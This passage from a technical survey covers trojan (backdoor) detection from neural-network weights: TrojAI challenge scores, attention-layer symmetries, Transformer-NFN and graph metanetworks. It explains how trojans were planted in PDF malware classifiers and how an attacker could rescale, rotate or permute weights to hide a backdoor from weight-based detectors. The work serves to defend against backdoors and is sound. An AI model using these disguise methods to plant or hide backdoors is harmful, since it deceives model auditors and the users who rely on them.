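| 9 | Text transformers | 0.77 | – | – | – |
| 10 | Object detectors | 0.88 | – | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classifiers | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | 0.99 |
| 12 | PDF malware classifiers | 0.67 (histograms), 0.80 (raw) | 0.91 | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Object detectors | – | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 14 | Navigation agents | 0.98 | – | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The histogram detector produced every SRI score in the weights column except the 0.80 in Round 12. In Round 11 its cross-entropy was 0.75, worse than always predicting 0.5. The Round 14 results are little help in comparing the methods, because all of them found nearly every trojan.

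Round 12 is the only one in which SRI tried both weight detectors. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023), the round had 120 training models, half of them trojaned. Each model was a network of two to seven layers that classified PDF files as malicious or harmless using 135 numerical features, such as the page count or the number of JavaScript objects. To plant a trojan, the testers identified the features that most influenced a clean model. In some harmless files, they set between 3 and 30 of these features to very common or very rare values, without changing the labels. A model trained on these files learned to associate that pattern with harmless files.

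The raw-weight detector's AUC of 0.80, against 0.67 for the histogram detector, suggests that a network can learn better features than the histograms. The result is encouraging but comes from only one round. If the test set also had about 120 models, each score would have a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05, and the 0.13 gap would be about two standard errors of the difference.

### Simple statistics did better

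ICSI's detector scored 0.99 in the same round, close to the highest AUC of any entry, 0.992. It computes a long list of numbers from the weights and gives them to a random forest or to gradient-boosted trees, which are both ensembles of decision trees. The list includes:

- the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation
- measures of how lopsided and heavy-tailed the distribution is
- several matrix norms, the entropy of the distribution and the singular values
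- the rank, and the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest

ICSI can compute these statistics for a whole layer or separately for each channel. Whole-layer statistics are more compact, but channel-wise statistics can reveal a change confined to a small part of a layer.

No single statistic is enough to tell weight matrices apart. Both matrices in the earlier table have a stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value) of 8/4 = 2. But one has rank 3 and singular values that sum to about 4.83, while the other has rank 2 and singular values that sum to 4. A long list of statistics can therefore capture differences that any one of them would miss, without a network having to learn the statistics itself.

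Besides its 0.95 on Round 15's transformers, ICSI's detector had AUCs of 0.95 on a second set of navigation agents (Round 16) and 0.99 on Android malware classifiers (Round 17). Its AUC dropped to 0.72 in Round 18, on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks that looked for malicious traffic. The ResNets' larger size may explain part of the drop, since the malware classifiers of the two earlier rounds were small feedforward networks.

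The method was usually fast. Scoring all the models took about ten minutes in Round 12 but 34 hours in Round 13, where ICSI also computed singular values for many tensors.

Other TrojAI teams also used histograms and singular values as inputs. Perspecta-IUB, for example, combined basic statistics with histograms of the weights and of their absolute values, and added the largest singular values of convolutional layers. It tried several classifiers, including two developed for time series. SRI differed in using a symmetric network to process such features.

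### Adding triggered inputs

SRI's best results in Rounds 11 and 12 came from a variant that runs the suspect model on a set of triggered inputs rather than relying on weights alone. It computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the model's loss on those inputs. It then makes histograms of the gradients and their singular values and passes them to a network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the layers or the inputs.

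The AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.90 in Round 11 and from 0.67 to 0.91 in Round 12. The features were still histograms with 100 bins, so the improvement must come mainly from the gradients on triggered inputs. This makes sense because the weights a trojan uses may stand out only when the trojan is active. But a defender doesn't normally have inputs close to the real trigger, which this variant needs. The 0.91 therefore isn't evidence that a symmetric network can find a trojan from weights alone.

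In Round 13, the variant had an AUC of 0.51, no better than guessing. SRI suggested that the inputs may not have activated any trigger, or that the round's varied triggers may have left inconsistent traces. SRI then tried a symmetric network on tables that count how often the model mistakes each class for each other class on triggered inputs. Renumbering the classes reorders a table's rows and columns in the same way, which doesn't change the network's output. This network reached an AUC of 0.76, about the same as ICSI's weight statistics.

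SRI also used symmetric networks successfully on navigation agents. For each agent, it measured how small changes in the observations affected the agent's decisions, and gave the results to a DeepSets network that ignored the order of the observations. This detector's AUC was 0.99 in Round 14. Without further tuning, the same detector reached 0.98 in Round 16, which had new environments, compared with 0.95 for ICSI's statistics and 0.89 for the linear classifier. Symmetric networks could therefore be very effective in TrojAI when they processed a model's responses.

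### Why the weight detectors fell short

SRI offered two explanations for the weak results of its weight detectors. Ignoring the order of the layers may be too strong an assumption, and the histograms may contain too little information.

The first is plausible because some traces of trojans appear in a particular layer. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) found one in the last layer of image classifiers, where each row of weights belongs to one class. The row for the trojan's target class tended to have a higher average weight than the others, because the model must assign almost any image with the trigger to that class. The paper tested this on TrojAI models from seven families of convolutional networks.

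A TrojAI team from UC San Diego turned the finding into a detector using Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range. If five rows have sums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, the gap is 1.8 and the range is 2.1, so Q is about 0.86 and the last row stands out. Reordering the classes doesn't affect the test, but it has to be applied to the last layer, which SRI's detectors would have to identify from the weights.

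The detector that replaced the histograms with raw weights scored higher, which supports the second explanation. But ICSI's statistics are also crude summaries, and they were enough for an AUC of 0.99. The histograms may have summarised the wrong things. For example, an exact maximum reveals a single unusually large weight, which a histogram may hide in a wide bin. The classifier may also matter, because decision trees often learn well from a hundred or so examples, while neural networks usually need more.

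Another possible cause applies only to the raw-weight detector, which treats the columns of a matrix as interchangeable. This is right for hidden neurons but not for the 135 input features, whose order is the same in every PDF classifier. If trojans often used the same influential features, the detector couldn't learn which columns those were. Zhou and colleagues had found that treating the positions of inputs and outputs as fixed clearly improved predictions of the accuracy of house-number classifiers.

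These results do not show whether neuron symmetry itself helps or harms detection. In Round 12, both of SRI's weight detectors and most of ICSI's statistics ignore neuron order, so the comparison is between different invariant features. In Round 11, Huster and colleagues scored 0.99 both with and without sorting, so neuron order made little difference there. SRI's detectors also ignore layer order, and Reese and colleagues give no results for versions that keep it. The leaderboard did not test the evasion that motivated the design, because NIST scored the models as the testers had trained them, rather than shuffled copies.

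A clean test would be to train the raw-weight network and an equally large network without the symmetry on the same models, then score both before and after shuffling the test models. The symmetric network's scores wouldn't change. The test would show how much accuracy the other network loses, and whether it was more accurate than the symmetric one before the shuffling.

### The memory cost of raw weights

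SRI tried the raw-weight detector in only one round because of its memory requirements. Ten matrices of 1,000 × 1,000 contain 10 million weights, which take up 40 MB at four bytes each. The first linear map of the einsum layer then produces 128 numbers for every weight:

10 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 128 × 4 bytes = 5.12 GB

This is a single intermediate tensor. The example code also makes a rescaled copy of the same size, then produces 80 channels after pooling (3.2 GB) and 64 after the second linear map (2.56 GB). One layer therefore produces about 16 GB of intermediate results, most of which training normally has to keep until it has updated the parameters. Two layers would need about 32 GB. SRI found that networks for models of this size did not fit in its graphics card's 24 GB of memory.

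The PDF classifiers were far smaller. A matrix with 135 rows and 135 columns takes only 9.3 MB at 128 channels.

For BERT-base, the same first step would take about 29 GB of memory for the feed-forward matrices and 14.5 GB for the attention matrices. A designer could reduce this by using fewer channels or lower numerical precision, or by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. SRI took another route in its later work on language models. *TeleLoRA* (Lin, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) used a symmetric network to generate LoRA adapters.

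SRI never ran the raw-weight detector on a transformer. It ran the histogram detector on transformers in Round 9, which contained only transformers, and in Round 11, where NIST included a vision transformer. Reese and colleagues don't break down the Round 11 score by architecture, so the 0.77 from Round 9 is the clearest result for transformers. Huster and colleagues also averaged 0.77 on that round's transformers, but with extra training models and on a different test set. The histogram detector treated each query or key matrix as another layer with its own histograms. It had no information about which query matrix belonged with which key matrix, or which rows and columns made up a head.

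## Transformer-NFN and the symmetries of attention

Unlike SRI's histogram detector, a weight-space network can take into account which of a head's matrices belong together. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) introduces Transformer-NFN, a weight-space network that combines the paired matrices. It is invariant to the order of the heads and also to a continuous family of changes within each head, which permutation-equivariant networks don't cover. In a test that did not involve trojans, it predicted accuracy better than classifiers without built-in symmetry on about 126,000 small transformers.

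### Different matrices, same head

In the attention formula from the first section, a head compares tokens by computing XQ(XK)ᵀ. This equals X(QKᵀ)Xᵀ, so the query and key matrices, Q and K, affect the result only through the product QKᵀ. Likewise, the value and output matrices, V and O, affect the head's output only through VO.

Many pairs of matrices have the same product. For any invertible matrix M, an attacker or a harmless piece of software can replace Q with QM and K with K(M⁻¹)ᵀ. The product is then

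QM(K(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = QMM⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

The value and output matrices have the same freedom, since (VN)(N⁻¹O) = VO for any invertible N. This is the invertible-matrix symmetry of attention. Reordering the coordinates inside a head is the special case where M is a permutation matrix.

In BERT-base, each head has dimension 64, so M and N each have 4,096 entries that can vary freely. The 144 heads together therefore have about 1.18 million independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the function, or about 4% of the number of attention weights.

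The following example has two input coordinates and a head dimension of 2. The rows of M are (1, 1) and (0, 1).

| | Original | Changed by M |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of Q | (1, 0), (2, 1) | (1, 1), (2, 3) |
| Rows of K | (1, 1), (0, 2) | (0, 1), (−2, 2) |
| Rows of QKᵀ | (1, 0), (3, 2) | (1, 0), (3, 2) |
| Sorted query weights | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| Mean query weight | 1 | 1.75 |
| Squared Frobenius norm of Q | 6 | 15 |

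Sorting gives different lists for the two versions of the same head. A permutation-equivariant network also starts from different means, and because no reordering turns one version into the other, its design does not guarantee the same verdict for both. Using singular values does not remove the difference either, because their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm, which differs between the two query matrices.

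An attacker could use such a change to hide a trojan in a fine-tuned model, just as they could shuffle the neurons, because subtracting the reference model's weights would then leave mostly the effect of M. In practice, rounding errors make the outputs differ slightly, so the attacker would avoid matrices that stretch some directions far more than others, since these amplify the errors.

### When two attention layers compute the same function

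Head reordering and the two invertible-matrix changes were already known, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* lists all three. Tran and colleagues proved that an attention layer normally has no others. Their Theorem 3.2 compares two layers that each have h heads and read token vectors of length D. It has these conditions:

- The dimensions of the queries, keys and values are no larger than D.
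- Every head's QKᵀ and VO have full rank.
- Within each layer, no two heads have the same QKᵀ.

Under these conditions, the two layers give the same output for every input of any length if and only if the first layer's weights can be turned into the second's by reordering the heads and transforming each head i with invertible matrices Mᵢ and Nᵢ.

"Full rank" needs interpretation here, because QKᵀ is a D × D matrix whose rank can't exceed the head dimension. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) states the condition more clearly, requiring each of the four matrices to have rank equal to the head dimension. It also concludes that the two layers must have the same number of heads, without assuming this from the start.

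One direction of the theorem follows from the cancellations above. For the other, suppose two layers compute the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives a layer with twice as many heads whose output is always zero. Tran, Vo and colleagues prove that heads with different query-key products can't cancel each other out, so a sum of such heads can be always zero only if every VO in it is zero.

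The proof uses sequences that consist of one token followed by copies of another. On these sequences, each head's attention proportions depend on a single number computed from its QKᵀ. If those numbers differ between heads, the proportions vary in linearly independent ways as the tokens change. The full-rank condition rules out a zero VO, so each head in the first layer must have the same QKᵀ as exactly one head in the second, and the same VO as that head. A standard result on factoring matrices then gives M and N.

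The conditions exclude weights that can change in additional ways without affecting the output. If two heads have the same QKᵀ, they attend to tokens in the same proportions, and only the sum of their VO products matters. With one-dimensional tokens, VO values of 3 and 5 would then have the same effect as 4 and 4. If Q is zero, K can be anything. Tran, Bui and colleagues note that these exceptions form a negligible part of weight space, so training from random weights is unlikely to produce one exactly, although pruning a head by setting its weights to zero does.

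### Deriving the invariant layer

Tran and colleagues built their layer for a block with an attention layer followed by a two-layer feed-forward network. They began with a weighted sum of all the block's weights and, for each head, all the entries of QKᵀ and VO. They required the result to stay the same under every symmetry in their list, and solved for the coefficients using the same kind of parameter sharing as in the networks for multilayer perceptrons.

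The terms in Q or K alone have to disappear. Suppose the layer includes a weighted sum ℓ(Q) of the query weights and a weighted sum m(K) of the key weights. Multiplying Q by a number c and dividing K by c must not change the total, so

c · ℓ(Q) + m(K) / c = ℓ(Q) + m(K)

for every nonzero c. As c grows, the left side grows without limit unless ℓ(Q) is zero. As c approaches zero, the same happens unless m(K) is zero. Since this must hold for all query and key matrices, the coefficients themselves must be zero. The same argument removes the terms in V or O alone.

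The products can stay because M and N don't affect them. Heads can also change places, which means that an entry of QKᵀ must have the same coefficient in every head. This leaves only the sums over heads, S = Σᵢ QᵢKᵢᵀ and T = Σᵢ VᵢOᵢ. The result, equation 18 in the paper, is

I = Σ α(p, q) S(p, q) + Σ β(p) T(p, q) + γ Σ A(p, q) + Σ δ(q) B(p, q) + ε Σ a(q) + Σ ζ(q) b(q) + constant

Here A and B are the feed-forward matrices, a and b are their biases, and the sums run over all rows p and columns q. The Greek letters are learned coefficients, which are vectors if the layer has several outputs. Where a coefficient doesn't depend on an index, the corresponding rows or columns are interchangeable. For example, γ is the same for all of A because the symmetry allows both A's rows and its columns to be reordered. The block's input coordinates have a fixed order, so α has a separate value for every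 entry of S.

Transformer-NFN applies equivariant layers before this one. These layers replace each query matrix Q with ΦQ, where Φ is a learned D × D matrix shared by all the heads. This preserves the symmetry because M multiplies Q from the right, so Φ(QM) = (ΦQ)M. Applying a ReLU to the entries of Q would break equivariance. If M is −1, a weight of 3 becomes −3, and the ReLU gives 0 instead of the −3 that equivariance requires. Tran and colleagues therefore apply ReLU only to the feed-forward part of the weights.

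### What the sum over heads loses

Adding up the heads discards the pairing between each head's QKᵀ and VO. This happens, for example, in an attention layer with two heads and one-dimensional tokens, where each product is a single number.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First head: QKᵀ, VO | 2, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Second head: QKᵀ, VO | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| S | 2 | 2 |
| T | 4 | 4 |
| Output at token 1 for the input (1, 0) | 2.38 | 3.14 |

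The first head gives 88% of its attention to token 1 and the second gives 50%. In layer 1 the output is 0.88 × 1 + 0.5 × 3, while in layer 2 it is 0.88 × 3 + 0.5 × 1. The two layers compute different functions, but the invariant layer receives the same inputs for both.

Adding more equivariant layers doesn't help, because they turn Qᵢ into ΦQᵢ and Kᵢ into ΨKᵢ, with the same Φ and Ψ for every head, so the sum of the new products is ΦSΨᵀ. The value and output matrices behave the same way. The equivariant layers also pass information from attention to the feed-forward part only through these sums. So the output of a Transformer-NFN of any depth depends on a block's attention weights only through S and T.

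S is also the product of two large matrices, one made by placing all the query matrices side by side and the other by doing the same with the key matrices. Transformer-NFN therefore treats all ways of dividing these large matrices into heads as equivalent. Reordering coordinates across heads generally changes the layer's function, but it leaves S and T unchanged if both matrices in each product are reordered the same way.

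Summing over heads could hide a trojan that works through a single head. Such a head might use QKᵀ to find the trigger and VO to pass on a signal that changes the answer, and the sum would no longer show that this QKᵀ and VO belong to the same head. A change in one head would also be harder to notice, because if 12 heads vary independently and by similar amounts from model to model, their sum varies about 3.5 times as much as a single head.

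The symmetry doesn't require this loss. Tran and colleagues proved that their formula includes every invariant combination of the terms they started from, but those terms are products of at most two weight matrices. Multiplying QKᵀ by VO within each head and then summing over the heads would give an invariant equal to 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2 for layer 1 and 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6 for layer 2. Like the original terms, such fourth-order terms don't depend on M, N or head order.

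### Predicting the accuracy of 126,552 checkpoints

Tran and colleagues also created the Small Transformer Zoo, which contains 62,756 transformers that recognise handwritten digits from MNIST and 63,796 that sort news articles from AGNews into four topics. Each transformer has two blocks with two heads each. The training runs varied in optimiser, learning rate, dropout, regularisation, initial weights and the share of the data they used. Each run supplied four checkpoints, taken at epochs 50, 75 and 100 and at its most accurate epoch. Each task therefore has only about 16,000 separate runs, and checkpoints from the same run may be very similar.

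The task was to predict each checkpoint's test accuracy from its weights, and predictions were scored with Kendall's τ. The simplest baseline was an ordinary network on flattened weights. Others used statistics of the weights or decision trees trained with XGBoost. The last column shows results after Tran and colleagues doubled the AGNews training and test sets by adding a copy of each checkpoint transformed by random permutations and invertible matrices with entries between −1 and 1.

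| Predictor | MNIST, all | MNIST, accuracy over 80% | AGNews, all | AGNews, accuracy over 80% | AGNews, with changed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened weights | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.830 |
| Weight statistics | 0.881 | 0.856 | 0.841 | 0.812 | 0.793 |
| XGBoost | 0.860 | 0.884 | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.799 |
| Transformer-NFN | 0.905 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.912 |

Transformer-NFN had the highest score in every comparison, though often by a small margin. Its score of 0.905 on MNIST means it ordered about 95.3% of pairs correctly, assuming no ties, compared with 93.3% for flattened weights. Among MNIST models with over 80% accuracy, its lead over XGBoost was only 0.004, which is less than two standard errors. That subset is the most relevant to trojan detection, because clean and trojaned models should both perform well.

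The changed copies made a much bigger difference. The baselines' scores dropped by about 0.05 or 0.06, while Transformer-NFN's stayed about the same, as its design guarantees. A real attack would be harder for the baselines than this test was, because their training set included changed copies, half the test set was unchanged, and the changes affected only the transformer blocks. The final classifier layers kept their weights, and for MNIST those layers alone had been enough for a score of 0.847.

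The contribution of the attention weights is less clear. Given only the blocks' weights, Transformer-NFN scored 0.902 on MNIST and 0.909 on AGNews, almost as high as with the whole model. But each block contains both attention and feed-forward weights, and the experiment did not separate them. A larger Transformer-NFN brought little improvement. On AGNews, versions with one equivariant layer (2.9 million parameters) and two (38.1 million) both scored 0.913. This is consistent with the algebra above, since a second layer adds no new information about the heads.

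These scores can't replace a trojan test, because a network could rank models by accuracy almost perfectly and still be unable to detect a trojan. Poor training probably affects weights throughout a model, while an attacker tries to leave ordinary behaviour, including accuracy, unchanged.

### Detecting fine-tuning

A later study came closer to trojan detection. In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained 4,000 language models, each with 3 to 5 million parameters, on Shakespeare, then fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia with LoRA. A detector had to tell from a model's weights whether it had been fine-tuned. To make this harder, they fine-tuned only a random subset of each model's weight matrices.

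An ordinary network on flattened weights had an AUC of 0.62, and training it on symmetry-transformed copies lowered this to 0.59. A graph-based network that respects permutations but not the invertible-matrix symmetry reached 0.950, and a version that respects both reached 0.956. The labels recorded ordinary fine-tuning, not trojans. Detecting trojans is harder because it requires distinguishing harmless fine-tuning from fine-tuning that also plants a trigger.

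They did not run Transformer-NFN on this task, but they tested it on predicting the proportions of three text collections in a language model's training data. On 500 models with the same architecture, Transformer-NFN had an error of 0.294, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 is perfect. Both graph-based versions had an error of 0.204. This may be partly because they keep the attention heads separate, but the designs also differ in other ways.

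The two graph-based versions perform almost equally well, which suggests that respecting permutations brings most of the benefit on models that nobody has tampered with. The permutation-only version still receives both matrices of each head and the coordinates they share, so it can probably learn to approximate the products. Only the fully invariant version guarantees the same verdict whatever M an attacker chooses.

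### Residual connections and normalisation

The blocks that Tran and colleagues analysed have no residual connections, which are standard in modern transformers and add each layer's output to its input. Without them, one can reorder the coordinates between the attention layer and the feed-forward part of one block without changing any other block.

A two-coordinate example shows why this symmetry fails in a standard transformer. Suppose the stream contains (1, 2) and attention adds (10, 0), so the feed-forward part receives (11, 2). If we swap the columns of the output matrix and the rows of the first feed-forward matrix, attention adds (0, 10), the stream becomes (1, 12), and the feed-forward part effectively receives (12, 1). Without the residual connection, it would have received (10, 0) both before and after the swap.

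In a standard transformer, a single permutation applies to the entire stream. Wolanowsky and colleagues traced it through a complete language model. Reordering the columns of the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, requires matching changes to the normalisation parameters, the attention and feed-forward matrices of every block, and the final output layer. In *Hufu*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2024) proved the same property for transformer backbones and used it to hide a watermark in models including BERT and GPT-2. Using a method technically very similar to a trojan, they fine-tuned the models so that a secret reordering of the features activates a second behaviour, which the owner can use to prove ownership.

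Transformer-NFN doesn't match this symmetry. It treats the coordinates that an attention layer writes to as interchangeable within each block, which is wrong for a model with residual connections. It also assumes a fixed order for the coordinates that enter each block, so an attacker can change its classification by consistently reordering the whole residual stream. A fixed order may still be useful for fine-tuned copies of one model whose coordinates nobody has reordered, since a given coordinate has the same role in every copy.

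Normalisation layers add further symmetries. In a typical transformer, such a layer multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Doubling the scale and shift for one coordinate, and halving the corresponding row of the query, key and value matrices that follow, leaves the function unchanged. Wolanowsky and colleagues suggest handling these symmetries by converting the weights to a standard form. One way would be to multiply each scale into the matrices that follow and set it to 1.

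In the blocks without residual connections, normalisation also cancels any change in the overall size of its input. Doubling all the output matrices in a block therefore doubles T without changing the function. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaves out the scaling symmetries of normalisation and of ReLU neurons.

### Rotary embeddings and shared keys

Attention needs some way of representing the order of tokens. The original transformer added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the token vectors. Tran, Bui and colleagues show that this leaves the symmetries of attention intact, because it changes only the layer's input. Many recent language models use rotary embeddings instead, which divide the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The match between two tokens then depends on

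QRKᵀ

where the rotation R depends on the distance between them. Replacing Q with QM and K with K(M⁻¹)ᵀ now gives QMRM⁻¹Kᵀ. This equals the original only if M can change places with R, and it has to do so for every distance.

The matrix M from the earlier example fails this test. If the tokens are in the same position, there is no rotation and the products are equal. For a 90-degree rotation, the rows of QRKᵀ are (−1, −2) and (−1, −4) for the original head, but (−1, −4) and (−2, −10) for the changed one. Transformer-NFN would give both heads the same features even though they now compute different functions.

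The matrices M that work can only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates, which leaves two free numbers per pair. The identity is the only permutation among them. A permutation-equivariant detector that treats a head's query and key coordinates as interchangeable is therefore wrong for rotary models, because it ignores changes that affect the function. The rotation doesn't affect the value and output matrices, so they keep all their symmetries.

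Grouped-query attention also reduces the symmetry, because several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) explains that the heads in a group can then no longer change independently. If M alters the shared key matrix, every query matrix in the group needs the matching change. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves the corresponding result for rotations of the query and key matrices.

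The table gives the number of free entries in the permitted matrices M and N for a layer with 32 query heads and a head dimension of 128. The grouped versions have eight key and value heads.

| Attention layer | Query-key changes | Value-output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| Rotary embeddings | 4,096 | 524,288 |
| Grouped queries | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Both | 1,024 | 131,072 |

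Grouping also reduces the number of possible head orders, since a query head can move only within its group or together with the whole group. That leaves about 4 × 10¹⁵ orders, compared with 3 × 10³⁵ for 32 independent heads.

An attacker would still have many ways to disguise the weights. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) confirms that the simplest one still works in blocks like those of the LLaMA language models, which combine rotary embeddings with grouped queries. The attacker enlarges the query weights and shrinks the key weights by the same factor, which must be common to the whole group.

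Changes of this kind can also have innocent causes. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates value and output matrices to make language models easier to store at low precision. It doesn't use query-key rotations because rotary embeddings allow too few of them to be worthwhile. A detector that reads raw weights could mistake the value-output rotations for tampering, or miss a trojan in a rotated model. A detector fully invariant to the value-output symmetry would avoid both errors, except any caused by the lower precision itself.

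### The size of the products

Products such as QKᵀ are invariant but large. With a stream width of 4,096 and a head dimension of 128, Q and K together have 2 × 4,096 × 128 = 1,048,576 entries, while QKᵀ has 16 times as many (4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216). Wolanowsky and colleagues cite this growth as a drawback of their fully invariant version.

The ratio is the stream width divided by twice the head dimension. In most transformers, the head dimension is the width divided by the number of heads, so the ratio is half the number of heads. It is 6 for BERT-base and 16 for a layer with 32 heads. It would be 1 for a model with two heads, like those in the Small Transformer Zoo, so experiments on such models wouldn't reveal the problem.

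In a layer with 32 separate heads, the query-key and value-output products have about 1.07 billion entries in total, which take 4.3 GB at four bytes each. A model with 32 such layers would need 137 GB for the products alone. The implementation that Tran and colleagues describe stores a product for every head and every channel, so ten channels would need 43 GB for a single layer.

Transformer-NFN can avoid much of this storage because it only needs the sums over heads, which don't keep the heads separate. Multiplying the combined query and key matrices gives S directly, and S has half as many entries as those two matrices together. The number of learned coefficients is still a problem, because α has one for every entry of S. That makes 16.8 million for each output and channel, far too many to determine reliably from the few hundred labelled models in a typical TrojAI round.

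Treating the stream's coordinates as interchangeable would reduce these to two coefficients, one for the diagonal of S and one for its off-diagonal entries. The layer would then have the correct residual-stream symmetry but retain very little information about S.

Another option is a small summary of each head. The matrix QᵀQKᵀK is only 128 × 128, about a thousandth of the size of QKᵀ, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the largest 128 singular values of QKᵀ. In the example at the start of this section, these eigenvalues add up to 14 both before and after the change, while the squared norm of Q rises from 6 to 15. A detector based on weight statistics could use them in place of the singular values of Q and K, and compute the equivalent for V and O. The eigenvalues measure how strongly a head responds, but not which directions in the stream it responds to, so a trojan that redirects a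 head without strengthening it could go undetected.

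## Graph metanetworks and universal neural functionals

The equivariant networks described so far all required someone to work out the symmetries of a particular type of model by hand. This is easy to get wrong, as Transformer-NFN's treatment of residual connections shows. Two methods automate much of the work. Graph metanetworks turn the inspected model into a graph and process it with a standard graph neural network. A single detector of this kind can process models of different architectures. Universal neural functionals start from a short description of which tensor dimensions are permuted together, and an algorithm derives the layers from it.

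### The two-neuron network as a graph

Lim and colleagues represent each neuron as a node and each weight as an edge that carries the weight's value. The graph of the two-neuron network from the first section has five nodes: the inputs x₁ and x₂, the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂, and the output y. Edges with the values 1 and 2 run from the inputs to h₁, edges with 3 and −1 run from the inputs to h₂, and edges with 4 and −2 run from h₁ and h₂ to y. Miltiadis Kofinas and colleagues developed a similar design at about the same time and call their graphs neural graphs.

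A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers, called features, for every node and edge. It updates them in steps, a procedure known as message passing:

vᵢ ← U(vᵢ, Σⱼ M(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ)) and eᵢⱼ ← E(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ)

Here vᵢ are the features of node i, eᵢⱼ are the features of the edge from j to i, and M, U and E are small learned networks. Because all nodes share these networks and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, renumbering the nodes only renumbers the results.

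Suppose each message is the sending node's value times the edge's weight, and U applies a ReLU to the sum. The inputs start at 1 and the other nodes at 0. After one step, h₁ is 1 + 2 = 3 and h₂ is 3 − 1 = 2. After the second, y is 4 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 8, which is the network's output for the input (1, 1). If the hidden neurons are swapped in both layers, h₁ becomes 2 and h₂ becomes 3, but y is still 8. If only the first layer is swapped, y is 2.

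Message passing can thus run the inspected network. Lim and colleagues proved this for any feedforward network drawn as a computation graph, in which every use of a weight has its own edge. Such graphs are needlessly large for convolutions, because a 2 × 2 filter has four weights but, on a 32 × 32 image, may help compute 1,024 activations. In practice, Lim and colleagues use a smaller parameter graph with one edge per weight. Their proof doesn't cover parameter graphs with reused weights, though they expect a similar result.

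The designer doesn't have to list the symmetries in advance, because the graph network is equivariant to every renumbering of the nodes that leaves the graph unchanged. They only have to label nodes that are not interchangeable, such as x₁ and x₂.

### Encoding attention

Lim and colleagues represent an attention layer with one node for each coordinate of its input, internal vectors and output. Extra features indicate which head each internal node belongs to. If those features are just head numbers, swapping two heads changes their labels and can change the detector's prediction.

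Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, give each head its own groups of nodes instead. In BERT-base, a head would have 64 query-key nodes and 64 value nodes, connected as follows:

- Edges from the 768 input coordinates to the query-key nodes each carry two numbers, a query weight and the matching key weight.
- Edges from the input coordinates to the value nodes carry the value weights.
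- Edges with a fixed value connect every query-key node to every value node in the same head.
- Edges from the value nodes to 768 output nodes, which all heads share, carry the output weights.

Because query and key weights share an edge, their coordinates must be reordered together. Reordering the query coordinates alone produces different pairs of numbers, which is correct because it generally changes the function. The fixed edges connect the two halves of a head, so the two attention layers that Transformer-NFN could not distinguish have different graphs.

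Residual connections become edges that link each coordinate before a layer to the same coordinate after it. These edges mean that reordering the residual stream's coordinates preserves the graph only if the same reordering is applied in every block, as standard transformers require.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues proved that message passing on this graph is equivariant to reordering the heads and the coordinates within each head. Like other permutation-equivariant designs, the encoding does not account for the invertible-matrix symmetry and wrongly treats query-key coordinates as interchangeable in models with rotary embeddings.

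### Deriving layers from a description

In *Universal Neural Functionals*, Zhou, Finn and Harrison (2024) ask the user to name every dimension of every weight tensor. Dimensions that are reordered together get the same name. In the two-neuron network, the first matrix has the dimensions (hidden, input) and the second has (output, hidden). The method initially treats all dimensions as reorderable, but position codes can fix the order of the inputs and outputs.

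For each ordered pair of tensors, the algorithm lists the ways of grouping the source's indices with the target's. Only indices with the same name can share a group. If source and target share an index, the operation keeps it. If an index belongs only to the source, the operation sums over it, and if it belongs only to the target, the operation repeats the result along it. For maps from the first matrix to itself, this gives four operations:

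| Row index | Column index | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | Copy the entry |
| Shared | Separate | Sum the row |
| Separate | Shared | Sum the column |
| Separate | Separate | Sum the whole matrix |

These are the four operations in the layer by Hartford and colleagues. From the second matrix to the first, only the hidden index can be shared, which leaves two operations, summing each hidden neuron's outgoing weights and summing the whole matrix. Across all four ordered pairs of matrices, the layer has 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 coefficients. A recurrent network also has matrices that connect a hidden layer to itself. When such a matrix is mapped to itself, all four indices range over the same neurons, which allows 15 operations.

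Zhou, Finn and Harrison proved that the resulting layer can express every linear map that is equivariant under the permutations in the description. But such a description can't fully capture attention's symmetries. If heads and head coordinates are two named dimensions of one tensor, every head has to use the same internal reordering. If each head is a separate tensor with its own names, the heads can't change places. Both descriptions omit reorderings that the per-head graph covers and that an attacker could exploit.

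The number of operations also grows quickly with the number of tensors, because each ordered pair of tensors needs at least one. The 12 blocks of BERT-base contain 192 tensors, counting biases and normalisation parameters, which gives 36,864 ordered pairs. With 32 input and 32 output channels, a single equivariant layer would need at least 37.7 million coefficients.

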